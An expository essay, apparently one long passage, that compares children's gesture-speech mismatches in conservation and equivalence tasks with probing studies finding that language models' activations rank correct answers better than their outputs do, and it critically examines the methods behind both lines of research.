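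The adults seldom credited the child with the idea. In 18 of the 49 additions, the adult said that the child did not understand the procedure she had just gestured, and in only one did the adult say that the child knew it. In the other 30, the adult expressed the procedure only in gesture. For example, one man said that a girl had added the numbers on the left while he pointed at the two numbers that give the right answer when grouped. All but one of these 30 gestures differed from the child's in hand shape, motion or some other respect, so the adults weren't simply copying what they had seen.

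The teachers did no better than the undergraduates, and more experienced teachers did no better than less experienced ones, although the study could have missed small differences. Many adults said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the gestures or hadn't paid attention to them. In pilot work, the researchers also asked adults to rate how ready each child was to learn, and the ratings were unrelated to the children's mismatches. An adult may take in what a gesture means without realizing that a mismatch predicts learning.

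Well-chosen gestures shown twice on video are easier to read than the gestures of a child in a classroom. Goldin-Meadow and Sandhofer had 16 undergraduates watch children aged five to eight do conservation tasks in person. Each undergraduate watched between four and seven children and used a list of six to eight explanations to tick off the ones each child gave. They ticked an explanation 37 percent of the time when a child had expressed it only in gesture, compared with 7 percent when no child had expressed it on that task. Fifteen of the 16 undergraduates showed this pattern.

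Mismatching gestures also made the children's words harder to take in. The undergraduates recognized 82 percent of spoken explanations without gesture, but only 70 percent of those with a mismatching gesture. This suggests they processed the gestures even when doing so interfered with taking in the speech.

Goldin-Meadow and Sandhofer acknowledge that the list may have suggested explanations the undergraduates wouldn't have thought of themselves. They also note that conservation is a visual task, and that gestures may be harder to read in more abstract tasks. A child's meaning is fairly obvious when she holds her palms apart to show the width of a dish, but much less obvious when she points at four numbers in turn.

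Kelly, Singer and colleagues (2002), in *A Helping Hand in Assessing Children's Knowledge*, found this difference. Before any instruction, undergraduates identified over a third of gesture-only explanations in conservation, but only 6 or 7 percent of gesture-only procedures in equivalence problems when they chose from a questionnaire. Another group, who described the equivalence explanations in their own words, identified about 3 percent. Both equivalence figures are well below the one-fifth that Alibali and colleagues found, perhaps because Alibali's team counted a procedure even when the adult mentioned it only to deny that the child understood it.

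A five-minute video on how to read gestures raised the scores to 92 percent for conservation, and to 60 percent for equivalence among people who answered in their own words. They did just as well on gestures that the video hadn't covered. People answering the equivalence questionnaire didn't improve significantly. But these scores measure agreement with the researchers' coding, which the video had just taught. The improvement shows that the code is easy to learn, which supports its reliability but is weak evidence of its validity. The adults who read gestures without instruction are better evidence of validity, because nobody had told them what to see.

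### Attention and unspoken ideas

A coder who works from a list of expected procedures may force an unusual gesture into the nearest category. Garber and colleagues' coders had some freedom, since they also recorded gesture-only procedures outside the six common ones. Some of these came from the 37 children whose common procedures all appeared in speech. Alibali's adults had no list, but the researchers still had to sort what the adults said into procedures, so this test wasn't entirely independent of the researchers' categories.

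Pointing is harder to interpret, because a child might point at a number simply because she is looking at it. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues write only that a boy who pointed at all the numbers had "considered" them, but they still count his pointing as a procedure for adding them. Coders classified a girl's pointing along 7 + 6 + 4 = 7 + _ as "add all", but one of Alibali's undergraduates who watched her thought she had noticed the two 7s and canceled only the one on the right.

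Kelly and colleagues concede that strings of points "require some interpretation", and cite the rating study as evidence that the points convey procedures. The study gives some support for this, because a child who had merely noticed the number on the right would have no obvious reason to favor 17 over other wrong answers. But noticing that number might make 17 look a little less strange, and the ratings show only a small increase in acceptability.

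Gestures could still predict learning if they only reveal what a child has noticed. The stronger claim, that she has two procedures in mind, requires the coders to be right that she was thinking of adding the numbers.

Even a correct reading of a gesture doesn't show that the child is unable to put the idea into words. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that they can show only that children *do not* express it in speech, but point out that each child had six opportunities to mention the procedure and never did. They suggest that such knowledge is partway between implicit and explicit, because children can use it to judge a solution but rate it lower than the procedures they talk about.

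The lower ratings could also have a simpler explanation. A child might be able to describe adding all the numbers but leave it out because she thinks it is probably wrong. The experimenter asked only how she got her answer, not what else she had considered. Researchers could test this by asking her afterwards how another child might have got 17. If she explained it easily, that would suggest she had left it out because of the question they asked, rather than because she couldn't put it into words.

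## Why would a gesture carry what speech leaves out?

Even if coders read a child's gestures correctly, it isn't obvious why she would express an idea with her hands and not in words. She is explaining a problem to an adult and has no apparent reason to hold anything back. Psychologists have suggested that she has two ideas at once, that some ideas are easier to show than to say, that gestures mostly help people find words, and that she is only partly aware of what she gestures. Several of these explanations could be true together, but none accounts for all the evidence. A simpler possibility, drawn from a neural network that psychologists built to explain babies' behavior, is that an idea may be strong enough to affect one kind of behavior but too weak to affect another.

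### Two ideas at once

Goldin-Meadow and colleagues argue that a mismatching child has two beliefs about the same problem active at once. Their model applies to learning in which a new rule replaces an old one. Unless the replacement is instantaneous, the child will have both rules for a while, and she may then express one in speech and the other in gesture. They think the model fits less well when each new rule builds on the last, since the child may never have to choose between them.

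Psychologists had already looked for competing rules, usually by checking whether a child used different rules on different problems. But such a child might have only one rule in mind at a time. In 1989, Acredolo, O'Connor and Horobin came closer to showing that a child could consider several at once by asking about several answers to a single problem. Three Sesame Street puppets each gave a different answer to a conservation question, and children from kindergarten to sixth grade rated how likely each answer was to be right. On a question about number, 33 percent of the children thought more than one answer might be right, compared with 74 percent on a question about area. However, a child can accept a puppet's answer without having thought of it herself.

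Stronger evidence comes from the 1993 experiment by Goldin-Meadow, Nusbaum, Garber and Church in which children solved equivalence problems while remembering a list of words. The researchers reasoned that because mental capacity is limited, a child working with two procedures should have less left for the words than a child working with one.

As predicted, the discordant children remembered fewer words. They solved no more problems than the concordant children, so they hadn't given up words in exchange for right answers. They may still have tried harder for some other reason. The experiment shows that they used more effort, but not what they used it on. The effort could have gone into two procedures, or into one procedure that leaves out a number the child keeps noticing.

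The model also doesn't explain why the second idea so often ends up in gesture. If children randomly put one idea into speech and the other into gesture, about as many procedures should appear only in speech as only in gesture. But in Alibali and Goldin-Meadow's study, far more appeared only in gesture.

Goldin-Meadow and colleagues describe speech and gesture as two routes to a child's representations, and suggest that some representations are accessible by only one route. This doesn't explain why some would be accessible only through gesture. One possible reason is that researchers ask only how the child got her answer, so she describes the procedure she used, while her gestures show things she has noticed but hasn't used.

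### Ideas that are easier to show

The psychologist David McNeill argued that speech and gesture express the same underlying thought in different forms. A speaker has to say words one at a time, but she can show a shape, a size and a position in a single movement. If McNeill is right, people should tend to gesture the things that words express badly.

Alibali, Evans and colleagues (2009) review some evidence that speakers divide information sensibly between speech and gesture. For example, speakers are more likely to express an object's size in gesture alone when the listener doesn't already know it. But Alibali and colleagues leave open the possibility that some mismatches come from speakers having several ideas at once.

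The difference in form explains some conservation mismatches well. A child who holds her palms apart for the dish shows its width more exactly than she could describe it. The difference explains equivalence mismatches less well, because "I added all the numbers" is an easy sentence and many children say it. It also doesn't explain why mismatches become rare once a child has mastered a task. The glass and the dish are just as easy to show with the hands after she understands conservation, although she may prefer to talk about something else, such as pouring the water back.

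A weaker version of this explanation might still apply to equivalence problems. To say "I added", a child has to choose an operation, but she can point at the 5 on the right without deciding whether to add it, subtract it or ignore it.

Sotaro Kita, another psychologist, proposed that gestures also help the speaker. On this view, people gesture to try out ways of organizing what they know about space and movement, and so break it into pieces small enough to put into words. Gesturing would then affect what a person says. Alibali and Kita (2010) tested a related idea in *Gesture highlights perceptually present information for speakers* by stopping children from gesturing.

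Fifty children aged five and a half to seven and a half explained three conservation tasks, and then three more. For the second set, a randomly chosen group had to keep their hands inside a muff. Some of them still gestured by pointing with their elbows or moving the muff, but gestures showing visible features such as height and width fell from about four per child to 0.3.

Children in the muff talked less about what they could see ("this one is tall and this one is short") and more about what they couldn't ("they were the same length before"). If gesture simply relieved speech of things that are hard to say, they should have talked more about what they could see. Alibali and Kita conclude that gesturing draws a speaker's attention to what is in front of her. In conservation this can be unhelpful, because the best reasons for saying the amount is unchanged often concern things that are no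 longer visible.

### Finding the right word

Robert Krauss and other psychologists proposed a more modest role for gesture. They suggested that gesturing helps a speaker retrieve a word from memory, much as hearing "doctor" makes it easier to think of "nurse". If that is all gestures do, it would be a mistake to treat each one as a statement of what the speaker believes.

Some experiments support this. In 1996, Rauscher, Krauss and Chen found that people retelling a cartoon spoke more slowly and stumbled more when they couldn't gesture, but only in phrases with spatial prepositions, such as "under" or "through". Results are less clear from tip-of-the-tongue experiments, in which people hear the definition of a rare word and try to recall the word. Frick-Horbury and Guttentag found in 1998 that people recalled more words when they could gesture. In 1999, Beattie and Coughlan found a slight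 difference in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance.

Even if gestures help people find words, that doesn't explain most mismatches. Showing the width of a dish is an odd way to retrieve the word "taller". If the child was looking for "wider" and couldn't find it, she was still thinking about the width, as the coders say. Kita and colleagues also argue in *How do gestures influence thinking and speaking* that gesture affects learning and problem solving as well as speech. The muff experiment supports them, since it changed which facts the children mentioned and not just how fluently they spoke.

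Krauss's theory is still a reason to be careful when interpreting individual gestures. A hand movement during a pause may be part of a search for a word, and a coder with a list of procedures could mistake it for an expression of one of them.

### Knowledge that is partly explicit

Another explanation is that children are partly aware of the idea they gesture. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed that children's knowledge is at first built into things they can do, and they can use it only while doing those things. In her account, they then repeatedly recode it into forms that the rest of the mind can use, and they can put it into words only when it reaches the last of these forms. Gesture might express knowledge that is partway through this process.

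Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner divided knowledge into parts, some of which a person can represent explicitly while leaving others implicit. Someone who knows that a cup is full might represent the fullness, the cup, the fact that it really is full, and the fact that she knows it. A child who points at the 5 on the right might represent it as part of the problem without representing herself as knowing what to do with it.

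Both theories fit the rating study, in which children rated solutions from procedures they had only gestured between those from procedures they had spoken and those from procedures they had never expressed. But this explanation can easily become circular. Kersey and colleagues call the extra knowledge of mismatching children implicit "in the sense that they do not articulate it in speech". That works as a definition, but it can't explain why a child left the idea out of her speech, because it only repeats that she didn't say it. The explanation needs a separate sign that the knowledge is implicit, such as the ratings, and a reason why a half-explicit idea would affect the hands before it affects speech.

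### Making children gesture

Gestures might only reflect what a child already thinks. If so, making her gesture wouldn't change what she learns. Researchers can test this by telling a randomly chosen group of children to gesture.

In *Making children gesture brings out implicit knowledge and leads to learning* (2007), Broaders, Cook and colleagues told children to move their hands while explaining their solutions to math problems they couldn't yet solve. The children often added new and correct strategies that appeared only in gesture, but they still got the answers wrong. In a further experiment, the researchers then taught the children how to solve the problems. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, children who had been told to gesture later solved 1.5 more problems on average than children who had been told to keep their hands still.

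Some of the difference may be because keeping still held the other children back, though gesturing affected learning either way. Alibali and Kita cite a 2008 experiment by Chu and Kita in which adults who weren't allowed to gesture while imagining objects rotating were less likely to move on to a more efficient strategy. A third group of children, given no instructions about their hands, would show how much of the difference came from encouraging gesture and how much from preventing it.

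Broaders and colleagues conclude that telling children to gesture brought out ideas they already had. But the children may have got some of the ideas from gesturing. A child who has to do something with her hands might put two fingers under the 3 and the 4, and only then see that these numbers belong together. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could ask children to rate possible solutions before telling them to gesture. If a child already favored the solution she later gestured, she probably had the idea before she gestured.

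Cook, Mitchell and Goldin-Meadow (2008) studied how gesturing affects children's memory of a lesson. Live Science's *Simple Gesturing Helps Students Learn* reports that they divided 84 third- and fourth-graders into three groups and taught them to solve problems they had got wrong. One group learned to say that they wanted to make one side equal to the other, another learned gestures, and the third learned both. According to a release from the University of Rochester, where Cook worked, 90 percent of the children who had learned the concept with gesture, with or without speech, still remembered it three weeks later, compared with 33 percent of those who had learned it with speech alone.

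That is a very large difference, but the percentages leave out children who never learned the concept. Each group started with only about 28 children, so each percentage describes fewer than that. Excluding them also weakens the random assignment, because children who learn from speech alone may differ from those who learn from gesture.

Kersey and colleagues found evidence against the idea that gesture helps only because moving makes a lesson more memorable. In the experiment in which children either gestured or moved number tiles, both groups expressed the same grouping procedure with their hands, but the children who gestured remembered more of the lesson later.

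The content of the gesture seems to matter too. In another experiment, children who had to make correct gestures during a math lesson learned the most, those who had to make partly correct gestures learned less, and those who made none learned the least. The benefit depended on whether a child added to her speech an idea she had expressed only in gesture. This is fairly direct evidence that a gestured idea can become a spoken one.

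These experiments don't show that taught gestures work the same way as spontaneous ones. Wakefield and James (2015) taught children about palindromes, words that read the same in both directions, and gesturing helped only the children who were already good at working with the sounds of words. Wakefield and James also concluded that matches and mismatches scripted by an experimenter affect children differently from natural ones. But if spontaneous gestures work even partly the same way as taught ones, discordant children may learn more both because of what they already know and because they gesture.

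### Looking and reaching

Babies' behavior toward hidden objects has puzzled psychologists for a similar reason. At three and a half months, babies look longer at an event that would be impossible if a hidden object were still there, such as a screen that appears to pass through a box behind it. Yet they don't search for a toy under a cloth until they are about eight months old. Even then, if an experimenter hides the toy in one place several times and then in another, a baby will sometimes reach for the old place while looking at the new one. When the two disagree, looking is more accurate. As in a gesture-speech mismatch, the baby gives two different responses to the same problem at once.

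Many psychologists thought that the younger babies knew where the toy was but couldn't plan to move one object to get another. Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997), in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, tested this with 12 seven-month-olds. They first taught each baby to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. They then put a transparent or an opaque screen in front of the far end of the towel, where there was sometimes a toy and sometimes nothing. The baby had to make the same movement every time. Each condition had seven trials, and the babies completed the pull this often on average:

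| Screen | With a toy | Without a toy |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 5.1 of 7 | 2.3 of 7 |
| Opaque | 3.2 of 7 | 2.5 of 7 |

The trials without a toy show how often babies pulled the towel anyway. Adding a toy increased the number of pulls by nearly three with the transparent screen, but by less than one with the opaque screen. The babies had shown that they could pull the towel, so a lack of planning ability doesn't explain the failure.

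The evidence from this experiment is modest. Munakata and colleagues excluded another 12 babies, ten of whom hadn't learned to use the towel well enough. The difference between the screens was significant (*p* = 0.03) in a one-sided test, which counts only an effect in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have given a *p* of about 0.06.

Munakata and colleagues propose that a baby's knowledge of a hidden object can be weak or strong, instead of simply present or absent. They built neural networks to show how this could produce the babies' behavior. The mechanism works like this:

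1. What the baby sees activates a set of units that represent the visible objects.
2. These units activate a higher set, which represents objects whether or not they are visible. The higher units also receive their own previous activity as input, so they can remain active after a screen has covered the toy.
3. The higher units produce a prediction about what will appear next. If the screen moves away, the toy should be there.
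4. If the prediction is wrong, the baby looks for longer.

Reaching depends on the same higher units but needs them to be more active. Munakata and colleagues suggest this is because reaching is more complex and takes more effort, or because babies do it less often.

An example with invented numbers shows how a baby's looking and reaching can differ. Suppose the units for the toy have an activity of 1 when it disappears and keep 60 percent of it at each moment afterwards. Two moments later their activity is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If looking requires 0.3 and reaching requires 0.7, the baby will look longer at an impossible event but won't reach for the toy. If experience then strengthens the connections until the units keep 90 percent at each moment, their activity after two moments is 0.81, and the baby does both. The same representation has become stronger, without the baby gaining a second belief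 or ceasing to hide anything.

How strong a representation a task requires can also depend on what else the baby sees. Five-month-olds will reach for an object in the dark, and supporters of the planning theory took this as evidence for their view, because there is no cover to remove. Munakata and colleagues point out that a screen, unlike darkness, also gives the baby visual evidence that there is no toy in that place, which a weak representation has to overcome.

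Some people with prosopagnosia, who can't recognize faces after brain damage, relearn the correct name for a face faster than they learn a wrong one. Farah and colleagues attributed this to a damaged representation that is too weak for ordinary recognition but strong enough to help with relearning. If they are right, a single weak representation can explain why someone fails to give an answer yet learns it more readily, which is the pattern gesture researchers report in discordant children.

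The same reasoning could apply to gesture, though Munakata's network didn't model it. A child may have noticed the 5 on the right only weakly, enough to guide her finger to it but not enough to change what she says. A lesson could strengthen what she has noticed until she talks about it. This would explain why more procedures appear only in gesture than only in speech, and why children give the gesture-only ones middling ratings. A language model might fail similarly if its activations favor the right answer too weakly to change its output.

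The network shows that one weak representation is enough to make two behaviors disagree, so disagreement alone isn't evidence of two beliefs or of concealment. It doesn't show that mismatching children have only one representation, and there are two reasons to doubt that a single weak representation explains every mismatch. First, children express a few procedures only in speech. If speech always needed a stronger representation than gesture, a child who gestured freely should be able to gesture any procedure she could say. Second, some gestures seem to reflect more than a weak representation. A child who makes a grabbing motion under the 3 and the 4 while talking about adding all the numbers seems to be expressing a different procedure with her hands.

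Researchers could compare the two explanations by asking children to rate solutions repeatedly during a series of lessons. If a gestured procedure starts out weak, its rating should rise gradually before the child first describes it in speech. If the child is instead choosing between two well-formed beliefs, she might start talking about the second one without its rating rising gradually first.

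## What is the evidence that models hold answers they do not give?

In the rating study, children rated ready-made solutions they had only gestured above ones they had never expressed. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way. They take a question with several candidate answers and check whether the model's activations separate the right answer from the wrong ones better than its output does. Several studies report that the activations do, sometimes by a wide margin. The size of the gap depends heavily on what the researchers count as output, which can be the answer the model writes, the probability it assigns to an answer, or its judgment when asked whether a given answer is right.

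The research goes back to 2022, when Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, without using labeled examples. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used labeled examples to train a classifier on activations for the same task. Sorting statements one at a time is a fairly weak test of knowledge, though, because a classifier might mark "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as doubtful even if nothing in the activations indicates that the answer is Canberra.

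### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set a harder test, in which the right answer has to outrank wrong answers to the same question. They pair every right answer with every wrong one and define knowledge, *K*, as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

*K* = pairs ranked correctly ÷ all right-wrong pairs

The score can come from anything the model computes, so a researcher can calculate *K* once from the output probabilities and once from a probe. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and gets these invented scores:

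| Answer | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra (right) | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Melbourne | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Perth | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Brisbane | 0.02 | 0.10 |

One right answer and four wrong ones make four pairs. Canberra has a higher output probability than Perth and Brisbane but a lower one than Sydney and Melbourne, so *K* is 2/4, or 0.5. Canberra's probe score is higher than those of all four wrong answers, so *K* measured with the probe is 1. The probe ranks Canberra first based on the model's activations, even though the model would usually write "Sydney".

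If the probe had ranked Canberra just behind Sydney, its *K* would have been 0.75. That is still well above 0.5, but neither score would have ranked the right answer first. A gap in *K* can therefore appear even when the probe ranks a wrong answer first, and Gekhman and colleagues report separately how often *K* is exactly 1.

The calculation is the same as for AUC, but within a single question. Researchers usually compute AUC across many questions, where a probe can score well by detecting which questions are easy, since a model's answers to easy questions are more often right. Detecting easy questions doesn't help within a single question, because all the candidate answers are to the same question.

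Gekhman and colleagues count knowledge as hidden only if the average *K* from activations is higher than the average *K* from every possible score based on output probabilities. Nobody can test every possible score. The researchers describe their result as a lower bound because a better probe might find more hidden knowledge, but a better output score might also narrow the gap.

### A test on 1,700 questions

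In the main study, Gekhman and colleagues tested three fairly small models, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, each with seven to nine billion weights. They asked each model roughly 1,700 questions about who a person was married to, who wrote a book, which company made a product, or which label represented a musician, because these answers are hard to guess. For every question, they drew 1,000 answers at random according to the model's probabilities and had another language model mark them. If the reference answer was missing, they added it. They trained a linear probe on right and wrong answers to 2,000 other questions, filtered so that the facts in them wouldn't help with the test questions.

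They compared the probe with three scores based on the model's output. The first was the probability that the model would write the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. The second adjusted that probability for length, since long answers otherwise score low. The third was the probability that the model would say "correct" when shown a question and a candidate answer and asked whether the answer was correct. Including this third score makes the test much stricter. If a model would never write "Canberra" but reliably calls it correct, it has no hidden knowledge by this definition, because anyone could find the answer by asking about each candidate.

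The probe still had a higher *K* than the best output score for every model and every type of question. On average its *K* was 40 percent higher, for example 0.7 instead of 0.5. The lead was 57 percent for Gemma and 48 percent for Mistral, but only 14 percent for Llama. The model's own verdict was always the best of the three output scores. It is the reason the probe's lead was small for Llama, where the lead over the other two scores was considerably larger. Llama could often recognize a right answer that it was unlikely to write. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, a model about four times the size, the lead was 12.5 percent.

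One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.01. When asked to judge answers, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 0.98 probability of being correct. Only the probe ranked the two right answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones. But the probe's score estimates the chance that an answer is right, and its highest score was 0.465, so it rated every candidate as probably wrong, though the right ones less so. This resembles the children's ratings of gesture-only procedures, which averaged Maybe Wrong.

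For 56 percent of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was right. Yet for 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the published counts for the questions about spouses imply an average of more than 200 different wrong answers per question, and a random ranking would rarely put the right answer first.

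The practical benefit was much smaller than the gap in *K* might suggest. When the researchers let the probe choose among the 1,000 answers, it did only slightly better than the model's usual answer, which comes from taking the most probable token at each step:

| Model | Probe's lead in *K* | Usual answer correct | Probe's choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 57% | 22.7% | 23.7% |
| Mistral | 48% | 18.8% | 22.0% |
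| Llama | 14% | 22.1% | 25.4% |

Gemma had the largest gap in *K* and gained the least. This is possible because *K* counts every right wording ranked above a wrong answer, while choosing an answer depends only on which one ranks first. Some of the gain did not require a probe. Averaged over the three models, the usual answer was right 21.2 percent of the time, the most probable of the 1,000 answers 22.3 percent, and the probe's choice 23.7 percent. The probe's figure rose to 32 percent when the researchers added the right answer to the pool wherever it was missing, so much of what the probe could add lies in answers that the model practically never writes.

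This counts as hidden knowledge only if no fourth way of using the output would have done as well as the probe, and if the probe didn't get its ability from the labeled answers it was trained on. Gekhman and colleagues checked the second condition by training classifiers on only the wording of the questions and answers. These classifiers were right about 50 percent of the time, which is chance, compared with 64 percent for a probe that read activations. The probe therefore probably didn't just memorize useful facts, although 64 percent is a modest score.

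It would also help to know whether the model had ever encountered the fact. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) could check this in *LUMOS* because they used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They called a subject rare if its name appeared exactly once in that data. For rare facts, they report that right and wrong answers were 84 percent separable in the activations, but the models expressed the facts only 54 percent of the time. The two figures measure different abilities, so the 30 points between them aren't a gap in *K*. The difference between activations and output shrank in larger models.

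### Which token, and which skill?

In an earlier study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) showed how much it matters which token a probe reads. Researchers had usually probed the last token of the question or of the model's answer. The team instead probed the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", because changing it would change whether the sentence is right.

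Their probe had to predict whether an answer the model had already written was correct. As a baseline, they used several scores based on the model's output. The strongest was usually the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer, on the theory that a model's score for a token is lower when it is less certain. Each figure in the table is an AUC:

| Method | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, math | Llama, trivia | Llama, math |
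|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on last token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe on exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Moving the probe to the exact answer helped in every case. If the researchers had probed only the last token, they would have concluded that Mistral's activations predicted errors on trivia slightly less well than its logits did. So a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing. In the table, the probe's advantage over the output was much smaller for Llama than for Mistral, as it was in the later study by Gekhman and colleagues, but it was large for both on Winobias, a set of questions about whom a pronoun refers to.

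However, a probe that predicts a model's errors doesn't show that the model has the right answer. These AUCs compare answers to different questions, so the probe may have detected that some questions were hard. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) also cites work attributing much of such probes' accuracy to superficial patterns in the questions.

Orgad and colleagues also ran a test closer to the definition of hidden knowledge. They had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to pick one answer. This gave the right answer more often than taking the model's default answer, its most frequent answer or a random one. For some groups of questions, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. It rose most where the model mostly gave one wrong answer, alternated between a right and a wrong one, or gave many different answers. It rose little where the model was usually right, though there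 was also little room for improvement.

The researchers didn't use an output score to choose answers in this test, so the result doesn't rule out that the model already gave those right answers a higher probability when it wrote them. The later study addressed this by also choosing answers by output probability.

Orgad and colleagues then trained each probe on one set of questions and tested it on others. The probes transferred mainly between tasks that needed a similar skill, such as two sets of factual questions or two sets that tested common sense. They rarely did better than the logits when the tasks needed different skills. Most of the raw AUCs were above 0.5, but the scoring treated a probe that ranked everything backwards as equal to one that ranked everything correctly, which makes an AUC below 0.5 impossible. Little of the apparent transfer remained after they subtracted what the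 logits alone could achieve.

The researchers conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth rather than a universal one. Gesture researchers have a comparable problem, since they need a new lexicon for each task. But a person coding gestures would probably notice if a lexicon from another task didn't fit, whereas a probe produces a score for any activations it receives.

### Answers that contradict common sense

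Some of the largest gaps come from questions that set the evidence against common knowledge. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), Ding and Zhang asked models about fictional worlds in which, for example, smoking prevents lung cancer, and the right answer has to follow the story. They trained a linear probe on questions whose answers agree with common sense, then applied it unchanged to 80 questions whose answers contradict common sense.

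The probe was right at least 96.9 percent of the time for every model, while the models' own Yes or No answers were right between 35 and 52.5 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Ding and Zhang count eight models, though their results list nine, from the Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families. The models ranged from half a billion to 72 billion weights, and the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's own was about as wide for the largest models as for the mid-sized ones.

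The output baseline here is much weaker than in the study of 1,700 questions. Ding and Zhang compared the probe with the more probable of two words, which keeps only the sign of the logit margin. They conclude that the models fall back on common sense, but their counts suggest that several models simply favored Yes. Two models answered Yes to all 80 questions, and three others did so at least 87 percent of the time. Because 47.5 percent of the right answers were Yes, a model that always says Yes scores 47.5 percent even if common sense has no effect on its answers. Such a model might still give Yes a higher probability when Yes is correct, as Villuri and colleagues found on their task, where the logit margin ranked conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. Ding and Zhang would need to rule this out before the answers could count as hidden from the output.

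It would also need to rule out that the probe was reading something other than the answer. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels they used to train it partly coincided with the format of the question. They therefore wrote new, more tightly controlled questions that separated real causes from mere correlations and from pairs of events with a common cause. The probe got all of these right on the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, but so did the model, which answered Yes to all 48 questions that described a direct cause and No to all 96 that didn't. The best evidence that the probe reads causal direction therefore comes from questions on which the model gave the answer it held.

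The form of the question also made a large difference. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model was right 26 percent of the time when the researchers asked whether one thing caused another, and 99 percent of the time when it had to choose between two arrows labeled A and B, one for each direction. A preference for the letter A doesn't seem to explain this. A was always the right option in a related analysis of these questions, but when the researchers relabeled Yes as A and No as B, the model chose the right option, again A, only 38 percent of the time. The model apparently could output the causal direction, but not in reply to a plain question. Ding and Zhang accept this, and place the failure in the step from the activations to a Yes or No answer. By the stricter definition of hidden knowledge, an answer isn't hidden if the model gives it in reply to a multiple-choice question.

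The researchers also tried to change the model's answers by shifting its activations along the direction associated with the right answer, but this had no detectable effect. They then took 42 questions the model had got wrong and replaced its last-layer activations at the last token with those from a question it had answered correctly. The model then got 24 of the 42 right, compared with 13 when the activations came from a random question. However, a model computes its answer directly from these final activations, so replacing them mostly copies over the answer to the other question. That answer would often be right by coincidence, so the result doesn't show that the model had the answer to the original question.

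### Two kinds of analogy

The size of the gap can also vary between tasks that sound alike. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of analogy, rhetorical and narrative. The rhetorical task used 80 Latin sermons by Augustine in which an expert had marked phrases that echo each other's structure, such as "strength might be weakened" and "health might be wounded". The narrative task used short stories that illustrate the same proverb with different characters and events. Both tasks required ranking candidates by how well they matched a given phrase or story.

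The researchers trained small probes on activations from Llama models. For the output baseline, they asked the models to write a score from 0 to 10 for each of 20 candidates. They also asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, closed models whose activations they couldn't read. The table gives mean average precision, which is 1 if all the true matches are ranked first and 0.5 if the only true match is ranked second.

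| Method | Rhetorical | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama (1 billion weights) | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Same Llama, written scores | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, written scores | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, written scores | 0.91 | 0.82 |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that Llama encodes rhetorical parallels but can't use them when prompted, and that it encodes narrative parallels only weakly. The closed models' written scores reveal both kinds of analogy, so the task itself doesn't explain Llama's difficulty.

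The rhetorical result has a serious problem because the probe may have had access to the most useful information in the task, the position of the phrases, while the prompted model did not. Phrases that echo each other usually stand close together in a sermon. When the researchers ranked candidates only by their distance in the text, without a language model, they got 0.98, which beats the probe. The probe's activations came from whole sermons, so they could contain information about position. For the written scores, the researchers shuffled the candidates to remove such clues.

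Llama's written scores were also no better than guesses. Both the 1-billion-weight model and the 8-billion-weight model scored a true match above a false one between 45 and 49 percent of the time on both tasks. This suggests that the models couldn't do the scoring exercise at all, in which case the result would be weak evidence about analogies in particular. If guessing can produce a precision of 0.35, the probe's identical figure on the narrative task may not reflect any knowledge either, although the two methods didn't necessarily rank the same mix of candidates.

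Before treating the rhetorical gap as hidden knowledge, researchers would have to rule out position and the difficulty of the scoring exercise as explanations. They could control for position by choosing false matches that are as close to the given phrase as the true ones, and for difficulty by replacing the written scores with a simpler question, such as which of two phrases is the better match.

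## How much of the hidden answer is already in the output probabilities?

When a model answers YES, it also computes a score for NO, and the difference between the two scores, the logit margin, can reveal more than the answer alone. Anyone who can see the scores can use them without reading the model's activations, so researchers have to check them before concluding that an answer is hidden. In yes-or-no tasks, most of the supposedly hidden answer is already in the scores. On hard factual questions, probes that read the activations still do clearly better than methods that read the output, although the comparison didn't include every strong output method.

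The children who rated solutions were in a similar position. If the experimenter had let them answer only Right or Wrong, they would probably have rejected most of the solutions they had expressed only in gesture, just like the solutions they had never expressed. On the four-point scale, they rejected the gesture-only solutions less firmly than the unexpressed ones.

### A threshold in the wrong place

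Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-weight model, 600 sets of premises. The model judged each set twice, once with a conclusion that followed and once with a false version made by a single change, usually a negation. It answered YES all 1,200 times, so it got half right. A probe tested on unfamiliar patterns of argument separated true conclusions from false ones with an AUC of 0.964. The model's logit margin, which required no training, reached an AUC of 0.887.

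The margin was above zero every time, but it was usually higher for true conclusions. Six invented margins show how this can happen:

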